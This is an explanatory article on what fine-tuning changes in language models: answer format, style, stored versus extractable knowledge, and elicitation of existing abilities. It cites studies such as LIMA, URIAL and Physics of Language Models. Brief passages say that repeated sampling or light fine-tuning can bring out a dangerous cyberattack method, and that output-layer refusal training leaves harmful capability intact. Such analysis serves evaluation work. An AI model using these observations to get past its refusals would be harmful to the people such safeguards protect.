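# Style, knowledge, capability and elicitation: what fine-tuning teaches a language model

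## What fine-tuning is and what it is said to teach

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing machine-learning model, usually on far less data than its original training used. A large language model begins with pretraining, which produces a base model. In pretraining, the network is trained to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Post-training is all the training that follows, and its simplest form is fine-tuning on example questions and answers.

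Fine-tuned models usually score higher on tests than their base models, but a higher score doesn't show what training changed, and researchers disagree about it. Training may have changed the style of the answers, added knowledge, or built a new capability. Or it may have made something the base model could already do easier to bring out, which researchers call elicitation.

### From continuing text to answering questions

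*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published the data and checkpoints from every stage of training. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The larger model took roughly 56 days to produce, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on post-training.

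A base model continues text, even when that text is a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" because lists of questions are common on the web. In another of Lambert's examples, two models both had the fact that George W. Bush was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, given a sentence on the subject to continue, named Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on the same base, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

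*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. Few-shot prompting, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) made widely known, gets around this without changing the weights. The user puts solved examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and the model continues the pattern with an answer.

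The line between the two phases of training has blurred since then. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. A recent base model may therefore have seen many questions paired with good answers, so saying that a model learned something in pretraining is less informative than it was in 2020.

### How post-training changes the weights

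In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and write or select a good response to each. The loss function is the same as in pretraining. For a prompt x and response tokens y₁, y₂, …, the optimiser raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each response token given everything before it. Lambert lists the practical differences from pretraining: the loss skips the prompt, so the model learns to produce responses rather than user questions; the learning rate is ten to a hundred times smaller; and a chat template wraps every exchange in markers that identify the speaker.

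Suppose one example response is "The capital of France is Paris." The update makes "Paris" more probable after the words before it. The step is smaller if the model already gave "Paris" a high probability, but the rule is the same. Much of the later disagreement arises because the procedure does not distinguish between teaching a fact and reinforcing a sentence pattern.

Preference training works on whole responses. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. The usual reward model gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a two-point lead gives a probability of about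 88%. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, sampling responses from the model and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Such training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs.

Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The smaller model is very unlikely to have had more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size, so the labellers were probably responding largely to something else, most obviously whether the model did as they asked.

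Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or running unit tests on code. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. Training samples several answers to each question from the model, adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of passes over the same questions. The model learns from the contrast between its own right and wrong answers, so it learns nothing from a problem when its sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

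The scores of Tülu 3 405B after each stage show how differently these methods act:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Preference training raised the chat score by 19 points, but mathematics got worse. RLVR, whose training problems included mathematics, then raised mathematics above its level before preference training. Factual recall hardly changed. Reporting only that a model "improved with post-training" obscures these differences.

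None of these methods has to change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. On GPT-3 this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that even without such a constraint, reinforcement learning (in which the paper includes DPO) altered only 5% to 30% of parameters, scattered through nearly all the weight matrices. A small change to the weights need not be shallow, just as a one-line change to a computer program need not be.

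### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known argument from smallness concerns the amount of data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their word for the training that follows) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model well.

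The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses were uniform in style.

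Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal to or better than that of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of cases. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because Zhou and colleagues trained that model from the same LLaMa base, using 52,000 examples. Judges still tended to prefer LIMA. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, using sixteen times as much data did not visibly improve quality.

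This is good evidence that a thousand careful examples can turn a strong base model into a presentable assistant. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, because the prompts asked largely for advice, explanation and creative writing, and the responses were judged by readers' preferences, which depend heavily on tone and layout. Lambert objects on these grounds that a few thousand examples can shift chat benchmarks without a matching gain on harder tasks. He also points to base models that learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Lambert sympathizes with the general idea and describes post-training as extracting potential from the base model, but expects that description to hold only for light training recipes.

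A more serious problem is that Zhou and colleagues never define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", which makes one of their own results hard to interpret. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and the model often lost track of a conversation after a few turns. When they added 30 sample dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They took this as a sign that the ability to converse came from pretraining and needed little to bring it out. A sceptic can read it as 30 dialogues teaching a model to converse. The hypothesis as worded doesn't decide between these readings, because it gives no test for when a model already has a capability. Written-out reasoning is equally hard to classify, because the steps are a format but are also how the model gets the sum right.

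Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the later quarrel to these loose terms. Supporters have variously cited the small number of examples needed, the small number of parameters changed, and the success of prompting, which changes none, without showing that these are evidence of the same thing. Critics have assumed that a model which already has a capability should reach its best performance after very little tuning, then shown that on many tasks it takes a lot. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose restating the hypothesis in terms of how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task.

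### From 5 to 70

In an invented example, a base model attempts 100 arithmetic word problems, and an automatic grader marks 5 of its answers right. Its developers then fine-tune it on 50 other problems with solutions, and it scores 70 on the original 100. At least four explanations fit this improvement, and each predicts a different result on a further test.

- **The grader could not read the earlier answers.** The base model may have written "so she has 42 apples left" and run straight on into another problem, while the grader looked for a number on the last line. Then a person who rereads the old outputs will find many correct answers in them.
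- **The model lacked a fact.** Perhaps most of the problems involve a gross, and the base model had no usable record that a gross is 144. Put that in the prompt and the base model should do well with no tuning. The tuned model should still fail on problems that need some other unit, one that the 50 examples never mentioned.
- **The model lacked a method**, such as carrying digits in long multiplication. Rereading the outputs or supplying facts would then do little for the base model, and so would asking it again. The tuned model should cope with fresh numbers, including longer ones than it trained on. If it can't, it picked up something narrower than the method.
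- **The model had the method but used it rarely.** It usually blurted out a guess, and worked through the steps about one time in twenty. Ask the base model each problem a hundred times, then, and correct worked solutions should turn up for most of them. Lucky guesses will turn up too, so someone has to check the working as well as the final number.

Some low scores occur because the grading program can't read the model's answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) studies how much of the gain from RLVR comes from answer format. In its pilot, a fixed extraction program found no readable answer in 45% of a base model's outputs, and most of the gain it recorded after training came from the model giving a readable answer more often. The size of the effect depends on the combination of models, prompt and extraction program, and the study's main estimate of the format share did not hold for the one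 larger pair of models that had gains to divide, so the figure can't be assumed to hold in other cases. Ettinger and colleagues also mention work in which repairing the prompt template raised scores more than the reinforcement learning under study.

If the base model also scores about 70 when given ten solved problems in its prompt, the change to the weights was not necessary for the gain. That result would still be consistent with all four explanations, because the solved problems show where to put the answer, may mention that a gross is 144, and lay out the method step by step. All four can also be true at once, each accounting for part of the 65-point gain.

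The explanation for a model's failure determines what data, if any, a developer should buy. If the grader was at fault, the developer needs a better grader. If the model lacks a fact, it needs training text that contains the fact, and if it lacks a method, it needs many varied worked solutions. If it knows a method but rarely uses it, RLVR is a natural choice, though RLVR has nothing to reward if the method never appears. The amount of data needed also varies widely. Lambert notes that small, focused datasets can do well for chat alone, but puts the supervised stage of Tülu 3, which also had to cover mathematics and code, at about a million examples.

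To explain the tuned model, a scientist needs to know whether the 50 examples supplied the method or only made an existing one more frequent. If they supplied it, the explanation lies in the examples and the weights they changed. Otherwise, it lies somewhere in the trillions of tokens the model was trained on earlier, and a close study of the fine-tuning data would miss it.

If the test covers the steps of a cyberattack instead of arithmetic, whether a score of 5 in 100 is reassuring depends on its cause. If the base model lacks the method, an attacker has to find 50 good examples of it, which probably takes someone who can already carry out the attack. If the model has the method but seldom uses it, an attacker needs only to keep trying, or to train it on examples that show little more than the form of an answer. If the grader could not read the outputs, the model was already giving dangerous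 answers, and the evaluator had them on file.

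## Style and output format

Output format is the form an answer must take for a reader or a program to count it as an answer. In the invented example of a model that rose from 5 right answers to 70, the grader may have been unable to read the earlier outputs because they were in the wrong format. Style covers features such as tone, length and layout, which can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. Post-training changes both format and style, and either change can be mistaken for a gain in ability.

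### One answer, two graders

In one problem from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The reference solution ends with four hash signs and the number 72. Suppose a language model writes, "She sold 24 in May, so that makes 72 clips." A strict grader that searches for a number after hash signs marks this answer wrong, while a lenient grader that takes the last number in the text marks it correct.

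If the model instead writes, "She sold 72 clips, 24 of them in May," the arithmetic is the same, but the lenient grader takes the last number, 24, as the answer and marks it wrong. The order of the numbers is therefore part of the format for this grader, though a human reader would consider it style. Anyone who says that training "only changed the format" has to specify the grader. A friendly opening line doesn't change either grader's result, so it is style for both graders and for human readers.

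### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They recorded the tuned model's answer to a question, taking the most probable token each time. Then, at every position in the answer, they gave the base model the question plus the answer so far and noted where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a token unshifted if it ranked first and shifted if it ranked below third.

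Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens from Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model were unshifted. In each of three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, and these were largely an assistant's stock vocabulary, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Most of the facts were at unshifted positions, including "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length in one answer about dogs. Shifts became rarer as an answer went on.

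Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is good evidence that the base model had the facts, but weaker evidence that it would have given the answer, because at every position it was continuing text the tuned model had written. Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important, which later work shows can be badly wrong.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5 with versions trained by RLVR. In one version, the predicted probabilities barely changed at over 98% of positions. That version scored about 25% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the base model scored about 8%. The team then had the base model write solutions, but used the tuned model's token wherever the two models' predictions diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution,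 under 4% of the text, raised the base model's score to the tuned model's level. Putting about 29 base-model tokens into the tuned model's solutions lowered its score to 8%. Many of the substitutes would have looked interchangeable with the original tokens to a human reader.

A list of the changed words doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed only style, either. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained for reasoning and found nearly the same figures after supervised fine-tuning, with 78.9% unshifted and 5.5% shifted. Many of the shifted words were formatting words. Yet *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics shifted words such as "But" and "So". These are discourse markers in a chat answer, and Lin and colleagues count discourse markers as style, but in a mathematics solution "But"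 may begin the sentence in which the model drops a wrong approach.

Lin and colleagues' other experiment avoids some of these difficulties because it leaves the weights alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three sample exchanges in front of the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. The sample answers have the manner of a polished assistant, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a short summary. OpenAI models then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety:

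| Base model | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With plain sample answers, and without the restyling or the general instruction, Llama-2 7B scored only 3.18. The prompt could not have supplied the facts for a thousand varied questions, so the base models must already have contained them. But URIAL also shows the model exactly the features that such judges tend to reward, and Lin and colleagues accept that mathematics, coding and agent tasks may still need tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) then tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, which includes a follow-up question in each conversation. The prompted models were competitive on the opening question, but most fell short of their official tuned versions, and they did much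 worse on the follow-up, possibly because none of URIAL's three examples contains one.

### Retraining only the output layer

A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final matrix, W, turns h into a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze the layers of a base model and trained only a correction to W, to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to those of its tuned counterpart. They define "superficial knowledge" as whatever such a correction can capture, because it can change the choice of token but not the processing that produces h.

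The table compares the base model, the base model with its new output layer, and the fully tuned model. It gives each model's accuracy on GSM8K and the share of harmful requests that drew a response with the worst possible harmfulness rating.

| Model | Maths: base | Maths: new output layer | Maths: fully tuned | Harmful: base | Harmful: new output layer | Harmful: fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
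| Llama-2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 92% | 12% | 6% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 29% | 0% | 0% |

On safety, replacing only the output layer achieved nearly as much as full fine-tuning. This makes sense because a refusal needs little more than a different opening, and the rest follows easily after "I'm sorry". It also means a model can become safe on this test while all the layers that would work out a harmful answer remain unchanged.

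In mathematics the new layer recovered 58% of the gain on average for the two Llama models, but only about 25% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen. The 58% includes improvements in method as well as style. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer it began "To find the total cost", worked out $204, $160 and $330 correctly, and then added them up to $894. The right total is $694, so the answer was still wrong, but the method was now right. The frozen layers did better arithmetic because the preceding text had changed.

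The grading method also makes the figure harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues took the last number in each response as the answer, but their base models often continued into hints and explanations, so some of the gain may come from stopping after the answer. A change to one layer can also be large, since the final matrix of Llama-2 7B alone holds about 131 million numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues would measure how much information the adaptation contains rather than where in the network it occurs.

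### What the first hundred examples do

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on increasing amounts of data to test whether the gains from post-training run out as early as the hypothesis implies. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer separately for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, calculation errors. With Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, format errors fell sharply after 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling at 1,000 examples and again at the full 7,500.

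Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as P = aD^(1/b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B, b was 7.66 in mathematics and 23.4 in coding, so ten times as many examples multiplied accuracy by about 1.35 in mathematics but only about 1.10 in coding. The steady improvement is therefore much stronger evidence against the hypothesis in mathematics than in coding.

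They also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one tuned on the thousand general examples from LIMA and the other on a thousand GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o chose between their responses using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24%. The judge did favour the more accurate model on questions that require chaining two facts together, so judges don't always prefer style to accuracy. The mathematics result still supports the earlier doubt about LIMA's preference ratings, which also applies to URIAL's scores.

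Raghavendra and colleagues report correlations to show that reasoning was behind the improvement. In mathematics, the total number of mistakes had an r² of 0.98 with reasoning errors and 0.93 with format errors, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. For the two-fact questions, the values were 0.99 and 0.83. These correlations are very weak evidence because they rest on four versions of one model (the base model and those tuned on 100, 1,000 and all the examples), and any two quantities that fall as training goes on will correlate strongly over four points. If one treats the two mathematics correlations as independent, the standard error of their difference is about twice the difference.

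The categories also overlap, so one response can count as both a format error and a reasoning error. In the two-fact task, the format check also flagged any response that jumped straight to the final answer, which meant that a missing reasoning step counted as a format error. The shape of the curves is better evidence, because format errors stopped falling while reasoning errors kept falling. A more direct test would be to correct the format of the early outputs by hand and grade them again. Even then, the results would not show whether the extra examples taught the model to reason or made it reason more reliably.

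### Style without the substance

A model can also learn the style and nothing else. In 2023 many developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues did the same in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

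Training on ChatGPT's answers made LLaMA's output look more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitator and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Coding and general problem-solving did not improve either. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expertise had mistaken confident, well-organised answers for accurate ones.

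Some of the drop in the Natural Questions score may be due to format. The test accepts only an exact match with a short reference answer, and a model trained on chatty paragraphs is likely to miss that even when it has the fact. A model can also store a fact that no question elicits. Format may also explain some of the improvement the paper reports. When the researchers trained the model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test, its score rose from 20% to 27%, but those answers were only a few words long, so they taught the expected format along with any facts. Even with these caveats, the imitation models convinced their readers without a matching gain in accuracy.

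Later work narrowed the paper's negative conclusion about imitation. Chat logs mostly contain finished answers, but developers now also train models on long written-out reasoning from stronger models. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that a model can learn to reason at length, checking and revising its own work, from fairly little of this data. Solutions with wrong answers worked almost as well as correct ones, but the structure of the reasoning was critical. The student model was therefore probably learning a way of working rather than the teacher's facts, and had to supply the content itself.

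Researchers disagree about whether this creates an ability or brings out an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour the student would not have produced by itself. However, *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that training on solutions polished by a stronger model can make a small model worse at mathematics, and attributes this to a mismatch with the small model's own way of writing, including the spacing around symbols. How well a model learns from an answer can evidently depend on features that don't affect whether the answer is correct.

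### When the steps do the work

Written-out steps resemble format, but they don't always fit the definition of style. They are a way of laying out an answer, a prompt can ask for them, and Chen and colleagues class them as restyling. Style should be removable without harm, which is true of the steps for 2 + 3 but wasn't for the bakery problem. There, the base model answered at once and got $203, while the fully tuned model wrote out each product and got $694.

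A language model's written steps serve as its working memory, so omitting them removes part of its method. The model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. Once it has written "$204", that number is part of its input, and the next token can build on it. Adding three numbers it has already written is easier than finding and adding them in a single step.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found that the choice of method often happens early. They had a base model with 0.6 billion parameters write solutions, with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supplying about 8% of the tokens, at the points where the two disagreed most. These points clustered near the start of the solution and were rich in words that set out a plan. With this help, the small model beat its own post-trained version. Some of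 the larger model's tokens may have supplied knowledge that the small one lacked, but the result fits the effect of "To find the total cost" in the bakery problem.

A model can work step by step and still get the problem wrong. In another of Chen and colleagues' problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. With its new output layer, the model stated a plan, set out the multiplication and answered 180 metres, as the base model had. It had overlooked "three times a week", and the correct answer is 540. Li and colleagues found that removing typical reasoning keywords from the training data had little effect. Within a worked solution, then, the phrasing can be style while the order of the steps is part of the ability.

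### The same chess game, written two ways

In the chess case, the format of the question matters rather than that of the answer. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes an attempt to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chat model to choose good moves. Some versions received all the moves so far in one block of standard chess notation. Others received the same moves one at a time, as alternating user and assistant messages.

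The experiment counted format failures, in which the model wrote commentary or gibberish instead of a move, separately from illegal moves. An illegal move has the right form but breaks the rules in that position, which suggests that the model has lost track of the board. Before fine-tuning, rates of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences due to the wording of the instructions, but models given the game as separate messages still made more illegal moves than models given it as a single block. None of them matched a related model built to continue text, which made illegal moves in at most about 0.25% of positions without any chess tuning.

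One possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 saw many games in block notation during pretraining and learned to track the board in that form, but that this skill did not carry over to conversation. The experiment also can't rule out that the fine-tuning was too light, and that more data or better settings would have closed the gap. At least one other model plays well with a different notation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained ChessLLM with Forsyth-Edwards Notation, which lists where every piece stands, and it reached an Elo rating of 1788, a strong club player's level. However, that notation also makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to work out the position from the moves.

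Willison (2024) describes a remedy that the blogger Dynomight found for a later chat model, GPT-4o. Adding three examples to the prompt helped a great deal, and so did having the model repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. With both, it played almost as well as the text-continuing version of GPT-3.5. Repeating the moves puts information already in the prompt into a form the model can use, much as writing "$204" does in the bakery problem.

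These cases suggest testing whether a clerk who can copy and rearrange text, but knows no arithmetic or chess, could supply the format. The clerk can find 72 at the end of Natalia's sum and write it after four hash signs, so the hash signs are not part of the ability to solve the problem. The clerk cannot turn $203 into $694 by rearranging text. The model has to write the steps itself, so for that model, on problems of that difficulty, the format is part of the ability. Chess falls in between. The clerk could copy the separate messages into a single block, and the chat model would then make fewer illegal moves, so its ability depends on a notation that someone else can supply. A score for its chess should therefore state the notation. An evaluator who tries only the separate messages will underrate what a user could get from the same model with a few lines of code that combine them.

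## Knowledge that is stored, extractable or expressed

GPT-3.5 lost track of a chess game more easily when the moves were in one notation than in another. Something similar happens with facts, so saying that a model "knows" a fact can mean three things. The fact may be stored, meaning the weights encode it in some form. It may be extractable, meaning the model can give it in reply to a question worded differently from the training text. Or it may be expressed, meaning it appears in the model's actual answer.

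Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a model trained on a biography of Abraham Lincoln. If it continues "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville", it has stored the birthplace. If it still can't answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?", the birthplace is not extractable by that question. Even a model that can answer may not express the birthplace, because it samples a wrong city or because its developers trained it to refuse. A low score on a test of factual recall doesn't distinguish between these failures, which need different remedies. Developers who filter a subject out of the pretraining data are trying to prevent storage, whereas refusal training mainly changes expression.

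### A hundred thousand invented people

When a model trained on the web correctly answers a question about Lincoln, it is hard to tell whether it learned the answer from his biography or from a quiz page with the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch only on data about them. Each person had six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. Anya Briar Forger studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program built six-sentence biographies from templates for one dataset, and the language model Llama wrote more natural ones for the other.

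The training data included every biography. For half of the people, it also included six questions with answers, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The model was then tested on the same six questions about the other half, and only exact answers counted as correct. Since no questions about those people had appeared in training, a correct answer had to come from the biography.

In mixed training, the model trained on biographies and questions together from the start. It answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly on the template dataset and 77.7% on the Llama-written one. In two-stage training, which is closer to how developers usually work, the model first trained on the biographies and was then fine-tuned on the questions. Accuracy on the template dataset fell to 9.7%.

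Even 9.7% overstates how well the model extracts knowledge. It got 33% of birth dates right, but these biographies always put the birth date straight after the name. Answering "New York" every time would score 13.7% on the employer's city. Those two attributes could account for nearly 8 of the 9.7 points, leaving about 2 for the other four.

The model had nonetheless memorised the biographies. It predicted the first token of each biographical attribute with over 99% accuracy, and after full fine-tuning it answered almost every question about the half used for fine-tuning. A model over five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, did no better on the other half. Forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because LoRA, which freezes the original weights, raised test accuracy only slightly.

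What did help was varying the biographies in pretraining:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test accuracy after fine-tuning on questions |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

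The fine-tuning questions contained no facts about the people in the test, so everything the models got right about them came from pretraining. Both models had memorised the facts, but the same kind of fine-tuning brought out nearly all of them from one model and almost none from the other. The gain from fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has stored.

### Where the model keeps a fact

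Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what the rewording changed. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's internal activations. They froze the pretrained model, apart from a very small adjustment to its input layer, and fed it biographies. At the position just before each attribute, they trained a probe to predict all six attributes from the model's activations.

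The employer came fifth in the fixed order. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time, roughly the level of guessing, until the words immediately before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, as if it had learned that the person with this birthday, this university and this major works at Meta. In the model trained on five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, the probe could read nearly every attribute at the first position, before the text had mentioned any of them. Shuffling probably has this effect because it makes the other attributes unreliable as cues, while the name always comes first.

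A second probe received only the person's name. Its accuracy closely tracked how well each model answered questions after fine-tuning, which explains why fine-tuning could not repair the failure. A question supplies a name and the kind of fact wanted. If the weights connect the employer to five sentences of context, the model can't retrieve it from the name alone. Fine-tuning on a question about Anya can link her name to Meta, but the question doesn't say where anyone else works, so training on it can't link their names to their employers. That would take further training on text about those people, which amounts to teaching the facts again.

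Someone should still have been able to find the employer by having the model recite the biography from the beginning and copying the answer from the fifth sentence. This is the same sort of help as putting chess moves into a notation the model handles well, and it requires no change to the weights.

Varied text about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and then did so for everyone whose biography had a similar form.

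### Questions before documents

Mixed training worked even with one biography per person. To find out why, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuned three pretrained models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters on facts about 10,000 invented people. Mixed training beat two-stage training by more than 38 points on unseen questions, although models trained either way had stored the biographies.

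For each fact, they compared the model's internal vector on reading the biography with its vector on reading the matching question. In two-stage training, training on the biographies first moves one vector towards a target that predicts the answer well, and training on the questions later moves the other towards a separate target. In mixed training, the same weights are adjusted for both at once, and the updates from a biography and its question pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 1 for facts the model later recalled. In two-stage training, the similarity stayed below 0.7 even during the question stage. So after mixed training, an unseen question usually produced a vector close to the one from which the model had learned to give the answer, but after two-stage training it usually did not.

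When the attribute was occupation, the two vectors passed the similarity threshold that separated successful from failed recall for 76% of people in the mixed model, compared with 20% in the two-stage model. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's probes well. However, most of the results come from comparing models trained differently, so they are stronger evidence of what accompanies good recall than of what causes it.

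A practical drawback of mixed training is that a developer who wants to add this week's news has no stock of questions about it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, proposed pre-instruction-tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions about other documents before it trains on the new ones. They tested this on Llama-2 with Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which were too recent to be in its pretraining data.

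The 7-billion-parameter model began at 9.5% on questions about the new films. Training on the articles raised this to 27.6%, and the usual fine-tuning on questions about other films then raised it to 30.3%. Two-stage training therefore fails less badly for a real pretrained model than for the biography models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had already practised answering questions, because its pretraining data contained many. But the model scored 72.2% with the article in its prompt, so without the article it still could not use most of what it had read.

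The best recipe trained the model first on questions about other films, then on those questions together with the matching articles, and finally on the new articles. It scored 48.1%. A slightly simpler version raised the 70-billion-parameter model from 46.4% to 62.7%. Order alone had a large effect. In one comparison on the same data, the score was 38.2% when the questions came before their articles and 27.2% when they came after. Pre-instruction-tuning also helped when the practice material came from subjects other than film, scoring 36.9% on the films against 23.6% for the usual method.

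These results complicate the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training selects a format. Practice with the format of questions can affect how a model stores the documents it is trained on next. If a developer introduces that format only after the documents, the model may be able to recite them but not answer questions about them.

### Recall in large models

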